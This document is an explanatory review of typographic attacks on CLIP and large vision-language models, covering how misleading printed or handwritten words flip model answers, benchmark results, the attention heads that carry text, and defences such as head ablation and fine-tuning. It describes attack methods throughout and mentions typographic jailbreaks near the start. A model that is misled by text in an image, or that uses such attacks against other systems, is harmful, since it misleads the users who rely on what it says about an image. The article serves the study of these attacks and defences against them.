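# Typographic attacks on CLIP and vision-language models, and their link to visual jailbreaks

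## How a handwritten label fooled CLIP in 2021

A typographic attack is readable text placed in an image to make an AI model give a wrong answer about what the image shows. The best-known example dates from March 2021, when researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper note with the handwritten word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and gave the photograph to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP labelled the apple correctly without the note, but answered "iPod" when the note was attached. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and traced it to the way CLIP represents concepts.

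Misleading words in an image also cause errors in large vision-language models, which join a language model to an image encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers) and can answer questions about pictures. In a typographic jailbreak, attackers write a harmful request into an image to get such a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Both attacks need a model that can read text in pictures, but it is harder to say whether they have anything else in common.

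### How CLIP chooses a label

Older image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from photographs that people had labelled by hand. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained two networks side by side. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training takes N matching pairs at a time (32,768 in CLIP's case), which makes N × N possible pairings of an image with a caption. For each pairing the model computes the cosine similarity

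s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖),

where f(I) is the image's embedding and g(T) the caption's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. In effect, each image has to pick its own caption out of 32,768, and each caption its own image.

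This procedure rewards CLIP for using anything in the image that helps find the right caption, and it doesn't specifically require CLIP to identify the object in the photograph. CLIP learned several skills this way, including reading.

CLIP uses the same matching for zero-shot classification, which requires no training on the candidate labels. A user writes the labels, usually in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP returns the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

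To get probabilities, the model multiplies each cosine by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, then exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one. With the factor at 100, a lead of 0.03 in cosine gives odds of about 20 to 1, so a very high probability can come from a small difference in cosine.

An invented example shows how a written word can change the winning label without erasing the object from the embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the first for apples and the second for iPods. The label "Granny Smith" has the embedding (1, 0) and the label "iPod" has (0, 1). A plain photograph of an apple has the embedding (0.8, 0.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with "Granny Smith" and 0.12 with "iPod", so "Granny Smith" wins. Now suppose a note reading "iPod" is stuck to the apple, and the written word adds (0, 1.2). The embedding becomes (0.8,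 1.3), the cosines become 0.52 and 0.85, and "iPod" wins, although the apple component is still 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and need not add up so neatly.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and to words

Goh and colleagues studied single units inside CLIP's image encoder. Many were multimodal neurons, which respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the word "spider". In their comparison, a person-detecting unit from an earlier image classifier responded to faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

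The idea was modeled on a finding from neuroscience. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that some cells deep in the human temporal lobe each fire for one particular person, whether the patient sees that person's face or reads or hears their name.

In the announcement that accompanied the article, OpenAI described a "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". CLIP's classifications draw fairly directly on such neurons. Goh and colleagues built a deliberately sparse classifier that used an average of three neurons per ImageNet class, and its top five guesses still included the right class 56.4% of the time. If the score for "piggy bank" depends on the finance neuron, writing "$$$" across a photograph of a dog should push the answer towards "piggy bank", which is what happened.

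In their author notes, Goh and colleagues describe another route to the attack besides the neurons. They credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read. Radford also proposed typographic attacks as a research direction once it emerged that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then ran the tests.

### What the tests measured

In the first tests, the researchers put wrong handwritten labels on several common household items, which often changed CLIP's classification. The researchers presented this as a proof of concept and gave no success rate.

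To measure how often the attack succeeded, the researchers used software to write the attack word onto photographs in one font at the same eight positions. CLIP originally gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a chihuahua, with much of the rest spread over other dog breeds. After the software added the word "pizza" eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. For a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written on it eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

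The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet validation images. A mid-sized CLIP model classified 74.2% of them correctly before any attack. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the model's top answer to the target class. The article reports these rates for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's internal activity.

| Word written on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
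|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues write that their most successful attacks worked 97% of the time while changing around 7% of the pixels. The best of the four rates above is slightly lower.

The researchers found the attack words "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text. They also searched the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks, and kept "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". An arbitrary word could be much less effective, and results vary widely even among the chosen words.

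Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, give a better idea of how an unselected word affects CLIP. They printed each of 150 category words in red across the middle of each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 images. When 12 broad categories such as "animal" served as both the printed words and the candidate labels, CLIP's answer changed in 93% of cases. With 138 narrower categories, it changed in 74%. The effect was smaller when the printed word was not among the candidate labels, with changes in 41% of cases for broad words and 28% for narrow ones. These figures include changes to labels other than the printed word, so the counting rule is looser than that of Goh and colleagues.

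Small details of the lettering also seem to matter, based on tests of individual pictures in *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021), done within weeks of the original article. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer, while larger words on the same car determined the answer. The word "beetle", which was not among the labels, produced the answer "bee". These results are anecdotal and don't show how often such errors occur.

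Controlled tests of handwritten notes on real objects took longer to appear. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) provided one with SCAM, a benchmark that pairs photographs of real misleading labels with the same scenes with the text removed and with digital imitations of the attack. They found that real text still shifts the predictions of CLIP-type models.

### Stickers, pixels and the Stroop effect

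Goh and colleagues compared their attack with adversarial patches, which are printed stickers with a computed pattern that makes a classifier mistake an object for something else, such as a toaster. They judged their success rates competitive with those of the patches, though the two attacks were tested on different models. They considered the typographic attack weaker because it works only on models with multimodal neurons, but stronger because it requires no computation or access to the model's workings, so a six-year-old with a pen could carry it out.

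Small changes to an image's pixels can override the text in it. Stanislav Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten stickers onto the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. When each sticker named the correct class, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, but the stickers did not protect it against an attacker. Fort then changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, a method researchers had long used against image classifiers, and CLIP's answer flipped to a third class despite the sticker. A new sticker flipped it back, and another round of pixel changes flipped it again.

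Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP with people using the Stroop effect, in which naming the ink colour of a word is harder when the word spells a different colour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that people in the original experiment took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words, against 63.3 seconds for 100 plain squares. People can slow down to get the answer right, but CLIP spends the same time on every image, and it made a great many errors when classifying such words by colour.

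The 2021 demonstration did not include an error rate, but Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have since measured one in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They printed ten colour words in ten inks and tested CLIP on the 90 images in which word and ink disagreed. CLIP picked the right word in 97.8% of them and the right ink in about 20%, where guessing would give 10%. The gap persisted in other fonts and on a larger set of 23,338 images. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonsense, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. The scrambled letters still covered the same part of the image, so the interference comes from words that CLIP can read.

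Newer models that answer in sentences show a milder and less stable version of this effect. Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open model, on images where the written word conflicted with the ink colour. It named the ink colour correctly in 60% of them when asked a short question about it, but in only 31.1% when told to ignore the word. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models on such conflicts and found that larger ones generally performed better, although they fell below chance on the hardest conflicts.

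Lemesle and colleagues found a limit to the analogy with people. When people name a picture that has a word printed on it, a word close in meaning to the picture slows them more than an unrelated one. With CLIP, closeness of meaning made no difference to how often the printed word changed the label. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image encoder represents the written word "dog" separately from a picture of a dog. That seems to conflict with the existence of a neuron that responds to both, but both findings can hold if some units respond to word and picture alike while the embedding as a whole keeps them apart.

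### The objection about labels

Within days of the article, some readers doubted that CLIP was making a mistake. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in the *Alignment Newsletter* in a personal capacity, pointed out that CLIP has to complete a caption for a picture of an apple with a note on it using one ImageNet class, and "An apple with a piece of paper saying iPod" is not on the list. CLIP may represent both the fruit and the note, but the narrow choice of labels would hide this. Shah cautioned against saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod".

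The invented example supports this if we add a third label, for an apple with an "iPod" note, whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8). That label's cosine similarity with the labelled apple is above 0.99, higher than for "iPod" or "Granny Smith".

A week later Shah reported that Noa Nabeshima had reduced the errors with more explicit labels, and concluded that CLIP does "know" about the apple and the paper. This overstated the evidence, because Nabeshima had tried only a small set of pictures and the new wording did not correct every example that OpenAI had published.

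Lemesle and colleagues tested the effect of label wording on their full set. Labels that made clear that X was the pictured object, such as "a red word label over a picture of a X", barely helped. With the narrower categories, CLIP's answer still changed in 63 to 70% of cases, against 74% with the ordinary template. Labels that also spelled out the printed word brought this down to 35%, but writing them requires knowing in advance what the note says. The wording of the labels therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, though not all of it, and CLIP's embedding often retains information about the object.

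Caption wording also can't explain the success rates for "trash" and the other searched words, because those rates came from a linear probe, which learns its classes from labelled photographs and uses no captions. The probe must still choose one of 1,000 classes, though, and none of them is an object with a note stuck on it.

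## Why CLIP reads, and what happens when reading is removed

If CLIP's embedding of the labelled apple still holds information about the apple, it should be possible to keep that information and remove the information about the word. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tried to do this with a learned projection, a matrix that turns an embedding into a shorter list of numbers.

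A first experiment tested how closely CLIP's image encoder links a written word to the thing it names. It left out the text encoder and compared photographs with pictures of category names printed on a plain background. CLIP picked the right printed name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, while guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time in either case. The link therefore exists, but it is weak, since the same model got 56.7% on ImageNet with ordinary typed labels.

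CLIP could also read nonsense strings. Materzyńska and colleagues printed 20,000 real words and 20,000 strings of random letters, and tested whether CLIP could match each one to its typed text. It succeeded for 76.4% of the real words and 61.8% of the nonsense strings. CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of the nonsense strings, so it must have learned something about letters as well as whole words.

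To remove this ability, the researchers trained a "forget to spell" projection on photographs with random words printed on them. Training moved each photograph's projected embedding closer to that of the same photograph without the word, and further from that of the word itself. They also penalized ‖I − WWᵀ‖, where W is the projection matrix and I is the identity matrix. This allowed the projection to discard directions in the embedding but discouraged it from distorting the rest. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 12.9%.

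On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. It also almost eliminated CLIP's ability to read, leaving it able to match only 1.4% of printed words to their text. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the separation of reading from object recognition was incomplete. An opposite projection, which kept the spelling and discarded the rest, worked best with 64 of the original 512 dimensions.

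### Captions that repeat the picture

Materzyńska and colleagues suspected that CLIP confuses words with things because photographs often show the two together, as when a packet is labelled with its contents. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of this in LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned images from the web.

Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30% counting near matches. The researchers call a caption that repeats at least one word from its image a "parrot caption". Their introduction gives the share of such captions as over 90%, but their table lists 664 million among 1,084 million images with text, which is about 61%. For many of these image-caption pairs, a model can find the right caption by reading a word or two,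 without recognising anything else in the picture.

Lin and colleagues then measured how much OpenAI's original CLIP relied on the text in images. The mean cosine similarity between images with text and their captions was 0.336. Painting over the text lowered it to 0.297, while painting over randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. Because CLIP scales up similarity scores, the 0.029 difference between these two results matters a good deal.

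They also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B. A model trained on 12 million random images reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 37.0% when none of the images contained text and 12.9% when all of them did. Captions that repeated the text did more harm than the text itself. In a smaller experiment with 3 million images that all contained text, accuracy was 19.3% when the captions repeated none of it, close to the 20.4% from random images. When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.2%. Some of that drop may come from the images themselves, since the text-heavy parts of LAION-2B are full of posters, book covers and slides, which teach a model little about the animals and objects in ImageNet.

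When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another vision-language model, on images containing text, its accuracy on questions about writing in photographs rose from 15.4% to 19.1%, but its accuracy on general questions about photographs fell from 71.1% to 68.9%.

LAION-2B's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a match score below 0.28. CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat the writing in an image, so LAION-2B can't show directly what the original CLIP learned from. Conceptual 12M is a better guide to the unfiltered web because its makers selected the data with fixed rules and without CLIP. In that dataset, 37% of images contain text and 6% of caption words appear exactly in the image. Web captions evidently repeat words from images even without CLIP filtering, and filtering probably makes this more common.

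The tendency to read text in images may then grow from one model to the next. Lin and colleagues compared images of single printed words with the same words as typed text, and found a mean match score of 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. They also trained a model on 107 million images with no detected text, and it scored 0.163. This model reached 52.6% on ImageNet, against 63.3% for OpenAI's, but it had only about a quarter as many training images, so the missing text may not be the cause of the gap.

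### The parts of CLIP that read

Filtering the data means retraining a model from scratch, so most repairs have started from a trained CLIP. PAINT, published by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues in 2022, fine-tuned the model and then blended the new weights with the old ones. Defense-Prefix, published by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui in 2023, left the image encoder unchanged and learned a token to add to the text label, which made the match between image and label less sensitive to writing in the image. Neither repair identified which parts of the image encoder recognize writing.

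In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in five CLIP models. The image encoders in these models are transformers, which split the picture into patches and process them through a series of layers. They also process an extra element, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. Attention heads move information from the patches to the class token, and CLIP computes the image's embedding from the token's final state. A written word can therefore affect the label only if some head carries information about it to the class token.

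The researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and passed 99% at the last layer in every model.

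To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = Σₓ (attention to patches with text in image x) / (attention to all patches in image x).

Attention here means the weight the head gives each patch when it updates the class token. Most heads did not give text patches more weight than other patches. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The probe's accuracy for words began to rise steeply only after these heads.

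That is still a correlation, so Hufe and colleagues changed the attention in the chosen heads directly. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value α and scaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α, so at α = 1 the head takes nothing from the patches. Typographic attacks weakened as α rose and strengthened as it fell, which is good evidence that these heads carry the written word into the embedding.

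The repair switches off such heads. Hufe and colleagues tried switching them off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept a head off if this improved accuracy under attack. They stopped before ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 dropped by a full percentage point. This removed 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most 10.1% of heads in any model.

Switching off the heads raised accuracy on the typographic ImageNet-100 by 17 to 22 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1 point. The model that gained most went from 46.7% to 68.8%. It had scored 83.2% without any attack, so it recovered about 60% of the accuracy it had lost to the misleading words. The method also helped a CLIP-based model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Misleading text had cut its accuracy on one set of pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

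### Choosing heads by what they pass on

A head can attend to a patch with text and still pass on something other than the word. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July, therefore score heads by their output as well as their attention. They draw many random directions in the space of a head's output and treat each as a guess at a concept. For a direction u, patch j receives the score

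aⱼ(vⱼ · u − o · u),

where aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, vⱼ is what that patch has to contribute, and o is the head's whole output. The score is high only if the head attends to the patch and the patch contains more of u than the weighted average. Heads whose high scores fall mainly on text are the ones to suppress.

This takes 1,280 images without class labels and less than a minute of computing per model. Dyslexify must retest the whole model for every candidate head, which took one to seven hours with the full training set on the three models Hufe and colleagues timed. Liu and colleagues compared the repairs on five CLIP models. Three of the test sets consist mostly or entirely of objects with misleading notes, and in a fourth, an image-editing model added text in forms such as neon signs and billboards. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

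| Repair | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Concept localization | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

For this comparison, Dyslexify chose heads using only a small sample of images. With the full training set, its averages on the first three sets were 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

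In November, the same group added a control in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They switched off random sets of late heads, 20 sets for each model. On average, this lowered accuracy under attack in three of the five models and raised it by at most 7.9 points in the others, while switching off the heads they had selected raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was larger than is usual for pictures without text. In the largest model, this reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also weakened the protection against attacks.

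These heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is legible. When the November study replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same in a small model (a correlation of 0.98) and fairly similar in a larger one (0.79). Yet scrambled colour words had largely stopped interfering with CLIP's answers in the Stroop tests. The ranking can therefore be used to identify the heads that carry information about writing, but not to establish where CLIP works out what a word means. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, studied that question using pairs of synonyms and pairs of words that only look alike. They found spelling and meaning competing in the early layers, well before the heads that Dyslexify switches off.

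### The price of not reading

A model that can't read is no use for invoices, road signs or medicine labels. Hufe and colleagues tested their repaired models on photographs of single words, with a short list of possible answers for each. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list, with one model dropping from 65.8% to 35.5%. The researchers recommend the repaired models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it. The November study doesn't measure the loss in reading ability.

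At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler way to stop CLIP from reading, which was to detect the text in each picture with software and blur it. This beat Dyslexify in all five models on the typographic ImageNet-100, by 10.8 points in one of them, and changed ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires an extra step for every image, whereas Dyslexify alters the model once. But because blurring protected better on this test, the main value of Dyslexify is what it reveals about CLIP.

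Neither approach lets a model read when the task calls for it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture, so a user can ask for an embedding of the text in the picture or tell the encoder to ignore that text. This works if the user knows in advance which they want.

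*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, which tests whether large vision-language models can ignore misleading text and still read text when a question requires it. The benchmark uses photographs that already contain writing and shows each one with and without an added misleading word. Some questions are about an object in the scene, and others are about the original writing, such as the number on a sign. A good model ignores the added word when answering either kind of question.

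Liu and colleagues used the object questions to test whether their July repair still helps when the image encoder is part of a larger model. It helped only a little. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, accuracy under attack rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.4% to 46.1% for Gemma3-4B, and barely changed for two InternVL3.5 models. In November the group compared its chosen heads with one random set of the same size. The random heads did equally well on the easy and medium questions, and the chosen ones did better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. So the evidence that a few particular heads cause the errors is much weaker here than in CLIP alone. One likely reason, which Hufe and colleagues had anticipated, is that these language models receive information from all the patches and not just from a class token, so the word can reach them by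 many more routes.

Training the whole model worked far better. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 16,000 examples each. One version saw only object questions with misleading words, which taught it to ignore text. The other saw an equal mixture of object questions and reading questions. The results for two of the models, in per cent, show the difference:

| Model | Training | Objects, with misleading word | Reading, no added word |
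|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| | ignore text | 97.6 | 15.3 |
| | mixed | 97.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 65.9 | 84.6 |
| | ignore text | 99.0 | 80.9 |
| | mixed | 98.5 | 84.3 |

The near-perfect scores on objects probably overstate how well the method works. The questions were multiple-choice, and the misleading word was always one of the wrong options in both training and testing, so a model could learn to rule out whichever option was written in the picture. Consistent with this, the mixed version of Qwen2.5-VL scored higher with the hardest misleading words (99.2%) than with no added word (98.0%). The reading scores don't have this problem, and they show that a model can resist misleading words without losing its ability to read.

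Waseda and colleagues also repeated the mixed training on one part of the model at a time. Adjusting only Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder lowered accuracy on objects under attack from 65.9% to 62.3%. Adjusting only the language model raised it to 98.5%, while reading accuracy fell by just 1.4 points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, adjusting the image encoder helped somewhat but made the model worse at reading, and adjusting only the language model again worked far better. These results come from one training recipe and one benchmark, but they suggest that whether a large vision-language model is misled by written words depends mostly on its language model, a part that CLIP doesn't have.

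## Misleading words in large vision-language models since 2023

Many of the large vision-language models that appeared in 2023 used a CLIP image encoder, so researchers expected typographic attacks to work on them too, and they did. Researchers have found it harder to establish how much of the weakness comes from the encoder and how much from the language model that processes its output.

### How LLaVA uses CLIP

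Most of the early tests included LLaVA, an open model with three parts. In version 1.5, the first part is an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. It divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches and produces a list of numbers for each, z₁ to z₅₇₆. A small network P, the projection layer, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then receives the sequence

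P(z₁), P(z₂), …, P(z₅₇₆), q₁, q₂, …, qₘ,

where q₁ to qₘ are the words of the user's question, and writes its answer one word at a time. InstructBLIP, another open model of the period, has a similar design but condenses the encoder's output before passing it on.

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, and it doesn't compare the picture with a set of labels. Its language model can use the question, so in principle it could give one answer about a piece of fruit and another about the note stuck to it. But all its information about the picture comes from CLIP, including a good deal about any writing. The image encoder processes the picture without the question, so it can't adjust its output to focus on the fruit when the user asks about the fruit.

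### Printing a wrong answer on each picture

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, tested how far the weakness carried over. They built a dataset called TypoD from photographs with questions in four areas: naming an object, giving its colour, counting, and answering questions that need common sense. They printed one randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a different colour or number, on each photograph. The questions were multiple choice, and the model had to reply with the letter of an option.

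Misleading text at a font size of 3 pixels lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the object questions from 97.8% to 81.2%, and text at 15 pixels lowered it to 40.0%. InstructBLIP's accuracy barely changed with text of up to 9 pixels, but fell to 62.2% at 15 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 may be more sensitive to small text because its encoder works at a higher resolution, which keeps small letters legible. Faint text did little harm. LLaVA-1.5 scored 97.6% with text at 20% opacity, but only 50.8% at 60% opacity.

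Colour and position mattered less than size and opacity. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 58.8% across 23 colours, and from 39.2% to 63.4% across 16 positions, with words in the corners doing the least damage. For the main tests the researchers chose white, fully opaque text of 15 pixels near the middle of the picture. These are the results in per cent on the smaller version of the dataset, which has 1,570 pictures:

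| Task | LLaVA-1.5, no word | LLaVA-1.5, wrong word | InstructBLIP, no word | InstructBLIP, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 97.8 | 35.6 | 97.8 | 66.4 |
| Colours | 89.5 | 59.5 | 86.8 | 59.5 |
| Counting | 74.4 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| Common sense | 88.3 | 45.7 | 83.3 | 59.4 |
| Overall | 87.3 | 45.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 |

A larger version with 20,000 pictures gave similar results for objects. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 97.9% to 45.4% and InstructBLIP from 97.9% to 65.6%.

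### Does the word draw attention away from the object?

Cheng and colleagues proposed that the printed word draws the image encoder's attention away from the rest of the picture, and that text supplied alongside the picture, whether a label or a prompt, can direct attention back to the object.

Part of their evidence came from Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a given score. They applied it to CLIP with a photograph of a cat that had the word "dog" printed on it. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat's face for labels containing "cat" and the printed word for labels containing "dog".

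They also gave CLIP labels that mention the printed word, addressing a 2021 objection that the usual labels cannot describe an object with a word on it. For 500 ImageNet pictures, they added options such as "an image of {label} with a word {typo} written on top of it". They report accuracy gains of 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. As before, writing such labels requires knowing the printed word in advance.

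Asking LLaVA-1.5 to focus on colours, shapes and composition reduced the overall loss from 42.3 points to 31.6. Asking it to describe the picture before answering reduced the loss to between 24.1 and 19.7, depending on how much detail was requested. Asking for a description and then a second, closer look reduced it to 18.2.

The paper's abstract gives a larger reduction, from 42.07% to 13.90%. The 42.07% figure is not in any of the paper's tables, but it is close to the difference between the overall scores of 87.3% and 45.2%. The 13.90% figure comes from an appendix, where the researchers added "unaffected by typographic texts" to their longest prompt. Adding the same words to the shortest prompt reduced the loss only from 31.6 points to 30.1.

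None of this establishes that attention is the cause. CLIP's image encoder never receives the label, so changing the label can't change what the encoder attends to. The heat maps show which parts of the picture matter for a particular label after the encoder has run. LLaVA's image encoder also produces the same output whatever the prompt, so if a prompt helps, it must change how the language model uses that output.

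The prompts show that information about the object reaches the language model. A description may shift the model's attention to the object, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. It may also help by putting the object's name into the text, where the model can use it when answering. Longer answers seem to help in general, since the longest prompt also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on pictures without a misleading word, from 87.3% to 92.3%. To test the attention explanation, researchers would have to alter attention directly, as Hufe and colleagues did in CLIP.

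A later experiment suggests that the meaning of the added word matters more than its appearance. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) altered only the added text in 600 attacked pictures. Two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, averaged 57.1% accuracy before any changes. Blurring the text, lowering its contrast, changing its font, tilting it or shrinking it raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changes that altered or removed its meaning, such as replacing it with gibberish or a vaguer word, raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures. The comparison is a little uneven because two of the five changes in meaning removed the text entirely.

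In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues kept a readable word on each of 1,810 pictures and varied its meaning. Words irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not they named something in the picture. Words that could pass for an answer did much more harm, especially if the picture didn't support them. This suggests that lettering doesn't mislead these models just by attracting attention, since an irrelevant word in the same place should then have misled them too.

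### Letting models choose the words

The misleading words in TypoD were random, so an attacker who chose them well might mislead models more often. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) used AI models to choose the words. The researchers asked models to tell apart similar kinds of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food in photographs, such as two makes of car. They placed the text in white strips above and below each photograph so that it didn't cover anything.

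One attack used the name of a random wrong class. Another used the name of a similar-looking class, found either by asking LLaVA-1.5 or by searching with its CLIP encoder. In the most elaborate attack, GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, suggested a wrong class and wrote a sentence to make it believable. For a photograph of an old Volkswagen, it suggested "Audi" and explained the car's look as "re-imagining an old design for a modern era". The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

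| Model | No text | Random class | Similar class (CLIP) | Similar class (LLaVA) | Class and description (GPT-4V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 38.9 | 50.9 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 22.4 |

GPT-4V was fairly robust to random words but lost more than half its accuracy to an attack it had helped generate. Tests with random words can therefore make a capable model look safer than it is. MiniGPT-4 lost the least accuracy, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to its poor reading ability, though its accuracy was already low. Searching for words with CLIP did more damage on average than asking LLaVA for them, so a simple measure of visual similarity was enough to find effective words.

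The descriptions had to fit the picture to work on GPT-4V. Adding a description borrowed from another image made the attack barely stronger than the class name alone on GPT-4V, but it did strengthen the attack on the other models. Telling the models to ignore the text helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA-1.5 a little, but made InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 worse.

### Handwritten notes on real objects

TypoD and the attacks by Qraitem and colleagues used digital text. SCAM, which Westerhoff and colleagues first released in 2025, uses handwritten notes, as the original iPod test did. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word or phrase. The dataset covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. In a clean version of each photograph, a patch in the note's colour hides the writing. A synthetic version puts the word back in a standard digital font. In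 every test, the model chose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and digital ones by 36. The average includes 13 models, all trained on fairly small datasets, whose accuracy changed by less than two points, probably because they had never learned to read well. The accuracy of LLaVA's image encoder fell far more than average, from 99.2% to 33.9%.

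The results also support the suspicion that filtering training data with CLIP spreads the weakness. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes, while one with the same architecture, trained only on the part of the collection that OpenAI's CLIP selected, scored 71.2%.

Westerhoff and colleagues then tested large vision-language models. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a selection of them.

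| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
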